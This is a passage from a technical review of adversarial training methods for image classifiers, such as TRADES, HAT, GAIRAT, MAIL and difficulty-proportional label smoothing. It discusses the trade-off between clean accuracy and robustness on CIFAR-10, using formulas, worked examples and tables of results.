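| PGD-AT | 0.92 | 0 | +0.60 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.61 | −1.17 | +1.80 |
| MART, β = 6 | 1.98 | −0.18 | +1.54 |

In this example, TRADES pushes the correct logit down on the clean image. The KL term falls as the two outputs move closer, whether the attacked one becomes more confident or the clean one less so. Its push of −1.47 on the clean image outweighs the +0.30 from cross-entropy. The two would cancel at a β of about 1.2, and below that the net push is upwards. This is one way a large β can reduce clean accuracy, although lower confidence doesn't always change the label.

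The example uses the same attacked image for each method. In practice, the methods would train on different attacked images, because TRADES perturbs images to increase the KL divergence while PGD-AT perturbs them to increase the cross-entropy, and because the networks would soon differ.

### Excessive margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, more than it needs to along certain adversarial directions. They argue that this hurts accuracy.

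Their remedy, which they first presented in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training* (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training set. If δ is the change that the attack makes to an image, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(x+2\delta,\,\tilde y)$$

where ỹ is the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to the attacked image x + δ, and γ is a weight. Suppose an image lies at position 0 on a line, the budget is 1, and adversarial training has put the boundary at 3. A boundary just beyond 1 would be enough. The helper image at position 2 carries the label of the class on the other side, which pulls the boundary back to somewhere between 1 and 2.

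Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds an excessive margin along adversarial directions, and concludes that this accounts for part of the trade-off. Existing remedies for robust overfitting tend to lower clean accuracy. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* adds helper images to these remedies and reports higher clean accuracy with no loss of robust accuracy.

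It is harder to show that the excess margin causes the loss of accuracy. The helper term opposes the KL term, much as a smaller β would, and in the TRADES sweep, lowering β from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and reduced robustness by 1.0 point. HAT therefore has to beat TRADES at its best β, not only at the usual one. HAT should also lose some robustness to larger perturbations, since it trains the network to change its answer at twice the attack's distance, where a person would normally still see the original class.

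### The definition of robust error

A more basic objection is that the usual robust loss has the wrong optimum. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, write p* for the true class probabilities and p for the network's. The usual loss compares the network's output at x′ with the truth at x. They propose SCORE, the *self-consistent robust error*, which compares both at x′:

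$$\text{usual: } \max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \qquad\quad \text{SCORE: } \max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Suppose there are two equally common images, each within the attacker's reach of the other. The first is a cat with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has a usual robust loss of 0.188, because the attacker can always substitute the other image. A network that outputs 0.55 for both has a loss of only 0.046. The usual loss is therefore lower for a network that is wrong about both images than for one that is right about both, which Pang and colleagues call an overcorrection towards smoothness. SCORE is zero for the network that outputs the correct probabilities. In a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 samples, a small network trained on the usual loss did not converge to the true probabilities,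 while one trained on SCORE nearly did.

That experiment used known probabilities. CIFAR-10 provides a single label per image, so nobody can compute SCORE for it. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing KL divergence with a true distance D, for which the triangle inequality holds. If M is the usual robust loss measured with D, S is SCORE measured with D, and C is the average largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, then

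$$|M-C| \;\le\; S \;\le\; M+C$$

The upper bound justifies minimising M in place of S. The lower bound shows that M can be pushed too low, because S can be zero only when M = C, and pushing M below C forces S away from zero. In the one-dimensional problem, C was about 0.12, and S began to rise when M fell below that.

Pang and colleagues suggest that this could explain robust overfitting, though they don't consider the explanation conclusive. It seems to describe a different effect, because in their example M keeps falling on the whole distribution while S rises. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, robust error on new images, which corresponds to M, rose.

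The image experiments test the replacement of KL divergence more than the new definition. Plain distances did badly in PGD-AT with a ResNet-18. The ordinary ℓ2 distance between the network's probabilities and the label never gave more than 78.5% clean accuracy at the three learning rates tried. Squaring it raised the best figure to 83.4%. The theory allows for squared distances, but it does not predict that they should do so much better. Pang and colleagues therefore used squared error in their main comparison, which averages five runs:

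| Training on CIFAR-10 | KL, clean (%) | KL, AutoAttack (%) | Squared error, clean (%) | Squared error, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.46 | 48.39 | 82.13 | 49.41 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 81.47 | 49.14 | 83.50 | 49.44 |

Squared error raises PGD-AT's robustness by one point and TRADES's clean accuracy by two points. The learning rates also differ, at 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for KL.

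A simpler explanation for the gain is that squared error gives less weight to examples the network gets badly wrong. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the gradient on each logit has size 1 − p under cross-entropy and 4p(1 − p)² under squared error. Both are 0.5 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the gradient is 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.04 under squared error. Pang and colleagues themselves note that the gradients of KL divergence may concentrate on images that the network has not learned. If one-hot labels are wrong for some attacked images, as Dong and colleagues argue, a loss that gives those images very little weight would help without a new definition of robustness.

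Larger networks appear to gain more, but much of that gain comes from a smaller β. In earlier work with KL divergence, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images had 85.97% clean and 60.73% AutoAttack accuracy. With squared error and β = 6, Pang and colleagues reached 86.64% and 60.78%, only 0.7 points higher on clean images. Lowering β to 3 raised clean accuracy by another 2 points, to 88.61%, and did not reduce AutoAttack accuracy in this setting (61.04%).

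Pang and colleagues also assume in their definition that the most likely class stays the same within the budget, though the true probabilities may change. With unlimited data, this assumption removes any conflict between robustness and accuracy, but they still expect some trade-off when data is limited. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, people misread some of the altered images, which suggests that the assumption fails for part of CIFAR-10.

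### The two directions of KL divergence

Swapping the two outputs changes the value of the KL divergence, but the more important asymmetry is in its gradients. Cui, Tian and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023), split the KL divergence into two losses that together have the same gradients. Write d_ij for the difference between the clean logits of classes i and j, and d′_ij for the same difference on the attacked image. The two parts are

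$$\underbrace{\tfrac14\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big(d_{ij}-d'_{ij}\big)^2}_{\text{trains the clean output only}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\log p'_i}_{\text{trains the attacked output only}}$$

where the first part treats the weights p_i p_j and the attacked logits as constants, and the second treats the clean probabilities as constants. A weighted squared error thus pulls the clean output towards the attacked one, while a cross-entropy pulls the attacked output towards the clean one. The squared error is the source of the −1.47 in the worked example. Its weights nearly vanish when the network is confident. For clean probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest weight between two different classes is below 0.01.

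Cui and colleagues let the squared error train the attacked output too, and take its weights from class averages instead of single images. The decomposition is exact, so the asymmetry exists, but only experiments can show whether it harms accuracy. The squared error of Pang and colleagues treats the two outputs of TRADES alike and raised clean accuracy, which is consistent with the asymmetry being harmful.

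A more recent method moves in the opposite direction. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, start from a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared difference between two attacked outputs, one from the attack's starting point and one from its end. They argue that a squared difference treats the two outputs too equally, and replace it with KL divergence in both directions:

$$a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{end}}\,\|\,p_{\text{start}}) + b\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p_{\text{end}}) + c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{end}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}})$$

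The first two terms are symmetric in form, but their weights differ, with b usually about half of a. The third term pulls the final attacked output towards the clean one, and its weight, c, is about as large as b.

A ResNet-18 trained this way had 57.46% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, 1.38 points more than one trained by the method with the squared difference. Networks trained with the third term were more accurate under PGD-10 than networks trained without it, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That ablation supports using the clean output as a target, but it doesn't test the unequal weights.

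Pang and colleagues improved their results by replacing KL divergence with squared error, while Liu and Ojha improved theirs by making the opposite change. They compared different pairs of outputs under different attacks, so the results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about which measure is better.

### Conflicting gradients

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (CA-AT), attribute the trade-off to how training combines the two losses. Let g_c and g_a be the gradients of the clean and attacked losses with respect to the network's weights, and s the cosine of the angle between them. They measure conflict as

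$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-s)$$

They prove that μ is at most of order ε² for an ℓ2 budget of ε, and d²ε² for an ℓ∞ budget in d dimensions. These are upper limits, so the conflict could grow but need not. Measurements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do show conflict during training.

CA-AT chooses a target γ for the cosine, such as 0.8, and replaces the weighted average of the gradients with

$$g^* = \begin{cases} g_a + \dfrac{\|g_a\|\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-s^2}-s\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;g_c & \text{if } s\le\gamma\\[2ex] g_c & \text{if } s>\gamma\end{cases}$$

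If the gradients are equally long and perpendicular, g* = g_a + 1.33 g_c, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the clean gradient. If they partly oppose each other (s = −0.5), the factor on g_c rises to 1.65. When the gradients agree closely, the update uses only the clean gradient.

Xue and colleagues justify the rule by citing the case where the gradients are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero and training stalls. But at s = −1 the factor in their formula is 1, and g* is also zero. The length of g* is proportional to √(1 − s²), so the update shrinks as the gradients approach opposite directions.

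Conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients is also weak evidence that a weighted average of the two losses is working badly. At any minimum of a weighted sum, the two weighted gradients cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. A network at the best possible trade-off would therefore show the strongest directional conflict, and the conflict could result from the trade-off rather than cause it.

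The reported gains are very large. The table compares CA-AT with an equally weighted sum, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Budget | Weighted sum (%) | CA-AT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.39 | 86.59 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 47.03 | 74.42 |
| AutoPGD | 8/255 | 39.96 | 63.01 |
| Targeted FAB | 8/255 | 65.38 | 68.61 |
| PGD | 32/255 | 38.77 | 70.33 |
| AutoPGD | 32/255 | 15.89 | 44.55 |

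CA-AT's lead at 8/255 ranges from 27 points under PGD to 3 points under targeted FAB. Quadrupling the budget lowers CA-AT's accuracy by only four points under PGD, yet AutoPGD finds successful attacks on another 26% of images at the larger budget. PGD evidently misses many attacks, which may be a sign of gradient masking. Even 63% accuracy would be remarkable for a ResNet-18 trained without extra data, since AutoAttack accuracies near 50% are typical. On CIFAR-100, where Xue and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, CA-AT's lead was smaller. Their measurements show that CA-AT reduces μ, but its robustness must be tested with stronger attacks before the results can support the claim that conflict causes the trade-off.

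### A limit on the clean loss

A weighted sum makes the user choose a weight without knowing what clean accuracy it will produce. Robey and colleagues instead set a limit ρ on the clean loss and look for the most robust network within it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\le\rho$$

The limit is only a rough proxy for a minimum clean accuracy. A cross-entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.45 for the correct class, and a network can still label most examples correctly at that probability.

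Their algorithm, DALE, turns the limit into a weight ν that changes during training:

1. Find attacked copies of the images, using gradient steps with random noise added.
2. Update the network to lower the attacked loss plus ν times the clean loss.
3. Change ν by a small step size times the clean loss minus ρ, and never let it fall below zero.

The weight ν on the clean loss grows while that loss is above the limit and shrinks once it is below, so training then puts more emphasis on attacked images. In the run that Robey and colleagues tracked, the clean loss started above the limit and met it after several epochs, after which ν declined.

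DALE's noisy attack is based on a separate result, that the worst-case loss has an equivalent form in which the attacker draws changes at random and is more likely to draw those that produce a higher loss. Training therefore does not need to find the single worst change. DALE uses an approximation to the best distribution for these draws.

All the networks below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last three rows use DALE's attack but keep ν fixed.

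| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Fixed weight, ν = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed weight, ν = 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| Fixed weight, ν = 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

Loosening the limit on clean loss lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness, so adjusting it controls the trade-off between the two. Robey found the same with a ResNet-50. DALE with ρ = 0.8 also beats PGD-AT and TRADES on both clean accuracy and robustness.

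Robey and colleagues conclude from the fixed-weight runs that DALE's robustness depends on adapting ν. The table only partly supports this. A fixed weight of 0.1 on clean images beats DALE with ρ = 0.5 on both measures, and it is 0.6 points less robust than DALE with ρ = 0.8 but 1.4 points more accurate on clean images. Only DALE with ρ = 1.0, at 51.7% robust accuracy, is clearly more robust than all the fixed-weight runs, and none of those runs used a weight below 0.1, which would favour robustness more. One would expect fixed weights to perform roughly as well as DALE, because once ν settles, DALE is minimising a weighted sum. Oddly, raising the fixed weight from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points, which may be partly because checkpoints were chosen by robust accuracy.

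The constrained form does have a theoretical advantage. For a weighted sum, the usual theory of generalisation covers only the total, so the clean loss on new data could be high even when the total is low. Robey and colleagues prove that their constrained problem has a solution whose clean loss on new data exceeds ρ by at most the sampling error of that loss. Their matching guarantee for robustness assumes that the attacked loss is similar on training data and new data. That guarantee may be very weak on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy can differ by more than 40 points between training and test images.

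## Experiments on weighting hard data points

Most adversarial training gives every image the same weight, although some images are much harder to learn. Some researchers think hard images should count for more, because they lie near the decision boundary and determine its position. Others think they should count for less, because the network can only memorise them. A third approach keeps the weights equal and gives hard images a weaker attack or a softer label.

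### Counting the steps of an attack

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* proposes GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that an attack can quickly make the network misclassify. The method rests partly on the claim that networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, and partly on the observation that late in training, the network already classifies most attacked images correctly. GAIRAT's developers argue that these easy images outweigh the few the network still has to learn, and that this causes robust overfitting.

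They measure hardness by running PGD for K steps from the clean image and counting the points along the way that the network classifies correctly. This count, κ, is 0 if the network is wrong from the start, and K if the attack makes no progress. The loss on the attacked copy then gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weights are as follows:

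| κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

The method divides each image's weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. In a batch with one image at κ = 0, one at κ = 5 and two at κ = 10, the first gets two thirds of the total weight, the second gets one third, and the other two get almost none. Raising λ makes the weights more equal, and an infinite λ gives PGD-AT. Because κ means little in an untrained network, the method keeps all weights equal early in training, for the first 30 of 100 epochs in the ResNet-18 experiments.

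With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT seemed to add a lot of robustness with little loss of accuracy. The figures are medians of five runs at the best checkpoint. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with five random starts of 40 steps each.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |

### Why the gain disappears under other attacks

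Both of these attacks maximise cross-entropy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, tested GAIRAT with other attacks as well, including the CW attack, which raises the strongest wrong logit relative to the correct one. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are averages over five runs. (The two MAIL methods in the table are their own.)

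| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

GAIRAT beats PGD-AT by 6 points under PGD but trails it by almost 12 under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-32-10, it trails by 8 points, at 40.30% against 48.46%. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT's gradients mislead PGD.

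Very large logits can make the gradient vanish, as an earlier section described. GAIRAT probably has the opposite problem. It gives almost no weight to images that withstand the attack, so training does little to make the network more confident about them, and their logits can stay close together. Cross-entropy then responds to all the wrong classes at once, so an attack that maximises it may not concentrate on the one wrong class whose logit could exceed the correct class's.

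Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and two wrong classes, A and B, have logits of 0.8 and 0.2. The attacker controls a number t between −1 and 1, which adds 0.3t to A's logit and subtracts 0.6t from B's. Setting t = 1 raises A's logit to 1.1, above the correct class's, so the attack succeeds. But A and B have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.20 at t = 0, so the cross-entropy changes there at a rate of 0.36 × 0.3 − 0.20 × 0.6, or about −0.01. PGD starting from t = 0 therefore lowers t until it reaches −1, where B's logit is only 0.8 and the network is still right. More steps would not help, because the cross-entropy is higher at t = −1 (0.89) than at t = 1 (0.86).

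Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the network's decisions, but reduces B's probability to about 0.0003. PGD then raises t and finds the successful attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), by Hitaj and colleagues, used this kind of logit scaling against GAIRAT and found it made PGD considerably more effective.

GAIRAT's developers concede that their method resists some attacks better than others, but reply that a defence trained on one attack can't be expected to stop every other. But PGD-AT also trains only on PGD examples, and its accuracy falls by 4 points when the attack changes from PGD-100 to AutoAttack, while GAIRAT's falls by 21. The weighting must therefore account for most of GAIRAT's drop.

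### Probability margins

Wang and colleagues defend weighting differently, arguing that the idea is sound but κ is a poor measure of hardness. One problem is that κ depends on the path PGD happens to take. For one image, PGD stalled after 14 steps and still had not fooled the model after 50, so κ was 50. A variant with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model on the same image at about step 15.

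Another problem is that κ can take only a few values. Some images with κ = 10, the highest value in the experiment, were still vulnerable, but GAIRAT gives them almost no weight. GAIRAT's published algorithm makes this worse. It does not check the image after the final step, so an image that PGD breaks only at the tenth step also gets κ = 10.

Their method, MAIL, replaces κ with a *probabilistic margin*, the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class:

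$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{j\ne y} p_j, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-b)}}$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the network's prediction is wrong. The constant b sets the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. Most of the experiments compute the margin on the attacked image. The weights come from this fixed formula, despite the "learning" in MAIL's name, and change only when the network's outputs change.

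MAIL-AT applies the weights to the cross-entropy of PGD-AT, with γ = 10 and b = −0.5. Its more accurate measure of hardness recovers most of the AutoAttack robustness that GAIRAT loses relative to plain PGD-AT, but MAIL-AT is still worse than PGD-AT by 0.7 points with the ResNet-18 and 1.4 with the WideResNet.

MAIL-TRADES, which weights only the KL term of TRADES, gained 2.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy over TRADES with the ResNet-18 but lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy. With the WideResNet, it gained only 0.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

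Two features may explain why this version remains robust. The cross-entropy on clean images is unweighted, so every image still pushes the network towards a confident answer. The weights also vary much less. With γ = 2 and b = 0, the largest possible weight is 7.4 times the smallest, compared with about 22,000 times in GAIRAT and over three million times in MAIL-AT. When Wang and colleagues instead weighted TRADES by κ, its AutoAttack accuracy was 44.40%, below that of plain TRADES but well above GAIRAT's.

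### Training with and without hard images

The argument for giving hard images less weight starts with training a network on those images alone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all epochs in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. The easiest images in each class looked much alike, while the hardest were varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

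They then trained ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random ones or the 10,000 hardest, with the same number from each class. PGD-AT showed no robust overfitting on the easy images. It overfitted on the random ones and failed to produce a robust network from the hard ones. Ordinary training on the hard images still gave useful clean accuracy.

In training on the full set, the network fitted the easy images early. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hardest images, while robust error on test images rose. Training on the hard images also made networks less smooth. After PGD-AT on the hardest images, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39 times as high as after PGD-AT on the easiest.

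Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem about Gaussian mixtures, in which hard data come from classes whose means are closer together. It is harder to learn the direction that separates the classes from such data, and an attack magnifies the resulting error. Suppose one classifier's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the best direction and another's has 0.5, and both are tested on data whose class means are three standard deviations from the best boundary. Their clean errors are 0.3% and 6.7%. An attack that moves inputs by one standard deviation raises them to 4.5% and 30.9%, so the difference grows from about 6 percentage points to 26.

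The theorem compares training only on hard data with training only on easy data, so it does not show that adding hard data to easy data does harm. In the paper's experiments, adding progressively harder images to the training set improved robustness, as long as training stopped early.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of removing hard training images. They ranked the images' difficulty by how often the network misclassified the clean version of each one during training. They measured robust accuracy with *adaptive auto attack* (A³), an efficient attack that adapts its random starting points and stops attacking images that seem hard to attack successfully.

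Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Removing more than about a fifth of the training set made robustness decline again.

They also trained networks on only 10,000 images, and the effect of hardness depended strongly on the attack budget:

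| Training budget | Easy images, clean (%) | Easy images, A³ (%) | Hard images, clean (%) | Hard images, A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46 | – | 77.60 | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 | 62.00 | 45.47 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 51.51 | 32.17 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 39.56 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Hard images are almost as useful as easy ones in ordinary training, but adversarial training on them with a perturbation budget of 8/255 produces a network that is less accurate under attack than random guessing.

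Even so, removing hard images may help more by changing the balance between classes than by removing those particular images, because the hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes. In an experiment with TRADES, removing the 5,000 hardest images raised A³ accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the 500 hardest from each class raised it only to 54.22%. Liu and colleagues kept the classes balanced in their subsets, so class imbalance cannot explain why training on hard images alone failed in their experiments.

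### A model of memorisation

Lee and colleagues explain the harm with a variant of the strong-and-weak-feature problem of Tsipras and colleagues. A normal data point has one strong feature, with mean ηy, and many weak ones, with a smaller mean βηy. A hard point has a *memorisation feature* instead of the strong one. This feature is as reliable as the strong one on training data but only as reliable as a weak one on new data. It represents whatever details let a network recognise one particular image.

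The attack budget ε lies between βη and η, so adversarial training doesn't use the weak features. It still uses the memorisation feature, which appears robust on the training set. With m normal and n hard training points, the ratio of the strong feature's weight to the memorisation feature's weight is m to n.

Suppose η = 2, βη = 0.5 and ε = 1, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth of the test points are hard. A classifier that never trained on hard points has learned nothing that helps classify them, so its predictions on them are no better than chance.

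| Test points | Clean, trained without hard points (%) | Robust, trained without hard points (%) | Clean, trained with hard points (%) | Robust, trained with hard points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.7 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Hard | 50.0 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| All | 92.9 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 78.8 |

Training on hard examples raises clean accuracy by two percentage points and lowers robust accuracy by the same amount. Removing hard images from CIFAR-10 had the reverse effect, as this model predicts.

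Lee and colleagues also prove that accuracy on normal points falls as the number of hard training points grows. In their formulas, this happens only if the classifier adds a non-zero constant to its score. With two equally common, symmetric classes, the best constant is zero, so the number of hard points does not affect accuracy on normal ones. The model therefore explains a trade-off on hard points better than it explains lower accuracy on normal ones.

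Their experiments give some direct evidence of memorisation. Networks trained with the 5,000 hardest images eventually classified almost all of them correctly under attack, while networks trained without them got almost none right. Part of this gap is expected, because the hardest images are the ones that networks tend to get wrong. Assigning these images random labels gave stronger evidence. Clean accuracy at the end of training fell from 86.82% to 82.31%, but A³ accuracy barely changed, from 46.07% to 45.67%. The correct labels of the hard images evidently helped with clean test images but contributed almost nothing to robustness.

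### Lower weights and softer labels

Since hard images still help clean accuracy, reducing their influence may be better than removing them. Liu and colleagues tried two ways to do this with a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. Weighting each image by the probability that the network gave its correct class under attack raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a 34-layer WideResNet from 44.48% to 46.15%. Mixing the label with a running average of the network's predictions, as in temporal ensembling, raised it to 51.17%.

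The weighting did not work with PGD-AT. When Lee and colleagues tried it using Liu and colleagues' code, clean accuracy fell to 25.91% and A³ accuracy to 21.93%. A possible reason is that the weight shrinks as the network gets worse at classifying an image. If the network gives the correct class probability p, the gradient on that class's logit has magnitude p(1 − p) instead of the usual 1 − p. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so a network that does very badly on a class would learn little from that class's images.

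Lee and colleagues soften the labels instead. Their method, *difficulty-proportional label smoothing* (DPLS), works as follows:

1. Train normally until shortly before the first learning-rate cut, counting the network's mistakes on each clean training image.
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty s of 0 and the hardest has 1.
3. For the rest of training, give the correct class a target probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.

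With λ = 0.5, the usual choice on CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label, an image of medium difficulty gets a target of 0.75 for the correct class, and the hardest gets 0.5. The table compares DPLS with removing the hardest tenth of the images and with uniform label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing and DPLS smoothed the labels by the same amount on average.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, A³ (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, A³ (%) |
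|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.19 | 51.80 | 62.88 | 27.36 |
| PGD-AT, hardest tenth removed | 86.44 | 52.56 | 62.28 | 28.05 |
| PGD-AT, uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 63.02 | 27.67 |
| PGD-AT, DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 62.95 | 29.33 |
| TRADES | 85.66 | 54.08 | 60.78 | 28.05 |
| TRADES, DPLS | 85.36 | 55.19 | 63.32 | 29.68 |

Uniform smoothing barely improved PGD-AT's accuracy under A³, while DPLS raised it by about two points with hardly any loss of clean accuracy, so it matters which images get the softer labels. Reducing the weight of hard images by the same measure of difficulty, without changing their labels, gave 86.10% clean and 53.20% A³ accuracy on CIFAR-10. This supports the view that the problem is the one-hot label, not the image.

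DPLS also raised A³ accuracy on the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes from 35.98% to 39.44%, a larger gain than on the five easiest, so its improvement does not come at the expense of the difficult classes.

Lee and colleagues derive the proportional rule from a theorem, but the support for it is experimental. In the proof, they minimise a linear function of the smoothing factors, which reaches its minimum at the ends of the allowed range. This would favour a sharp cut-off between smoothed and unsmoothed images rather than a proportional rule.

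On SVHN, accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap resembles gradient masking, though the A³ result suggests that some of the gain is real. In a longer comparison on CIFAR-10, DPLS reached 86.17% clean and 53.98% A³ accuracy, while knowledge distillation with weight averaging reached 88.28% and 53.49%. DPLS and weight averaging together reached 87.14% and 55.91%, so they seem to complement each other.

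### Weaker attacks on hard images

Another way to make hard images easier to fit is to attack them less. *Friendly adversarial training* (FAT) replaces the worst attacked copy of an image with the mildest one that still fools the network:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x',y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x',y)-\min_{k} L(x',k)\ge\rho$$

The condition requires the network to misclassify x′ by a margin of at least ρ, measured as the loss for the correct label minus the loss for the predicted label. In practice, PGD stops once the network makes a mistake, or a few steps later. If it stops after two steps of 2/255, the image has moved by at most 4/255 of the allowed 8/255. An image that the network never misclassifies gets the full attack.

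In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with FAT had 87.97% clean accuracy, 3.1 points more than with PGD-AT, and 43.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.0 point less. With the WideResNet-32-10, FAT gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point under AutoAttack. FAT therefore gains more clean accuracy than it loses in robustness, but it still trades one for the other. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that, at the best checkpoint, FAT loses 0.7 points under PGD-20 but 5.1 under PGD+, so the measured loss of robustness depends on the attack here too.

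*Max-margin adversarial training* (MMA), which Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each image its own perturbation budget. The budget roughly equals the image's distance from the decision boundary, up to a maximum, so an image 3/255 from the boundary would train with a budget of about 3/255. The budgets grow as the network improves and the distances increase.

Liu and colleagues found that instance-wise adversarial training, a related method that also adjusts the budgets, gave hard images smaller ones. They see this as support for their view that remedies for robust overfitting work by keeping the network from fitting hard attacked images.

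Wang and Liu question whether hard images are under-trained. They compared a robust network's outputs on clean and attacked copies of the same image, and found that the outputs changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that the network has already learned the images where the attack succeeds too well, in the sense that it ignores perturbations of them as noise.

Their method, *robust perception adversarial training* (RPAT), adds a term to the loss that encourages the output to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, instead of staying as constant as possible. For example, if the correct class had probability 0.70 on the clean image and 0.40 on the attacked copy, a smooth change would put it near 0.55 halfway between them. This gradual change is meant to help the network place the boundary properly.

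A simpler possible explanation for the small output changes on failed images is that these images started close to the decision boundary, or on the wrong side of it. With two classes, an image with a probability of 0.55 for the correct class becomes an error after a drop of just over 0.05, while an image that starts at 0.95 can drop by 0.40 and still be classified correctly. Still, the finding shows that a penalty on output changes, such as the KL term in TRADES, may have little left to correct on the images that fail.

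### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement over weights comes from different measures of hardness.

| Work | What makes an image hard | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* | PGD breaks it in few steps | More weight |
| Wang and colleagues | Low or negative probabilistic margin, usually under attack | More weight |
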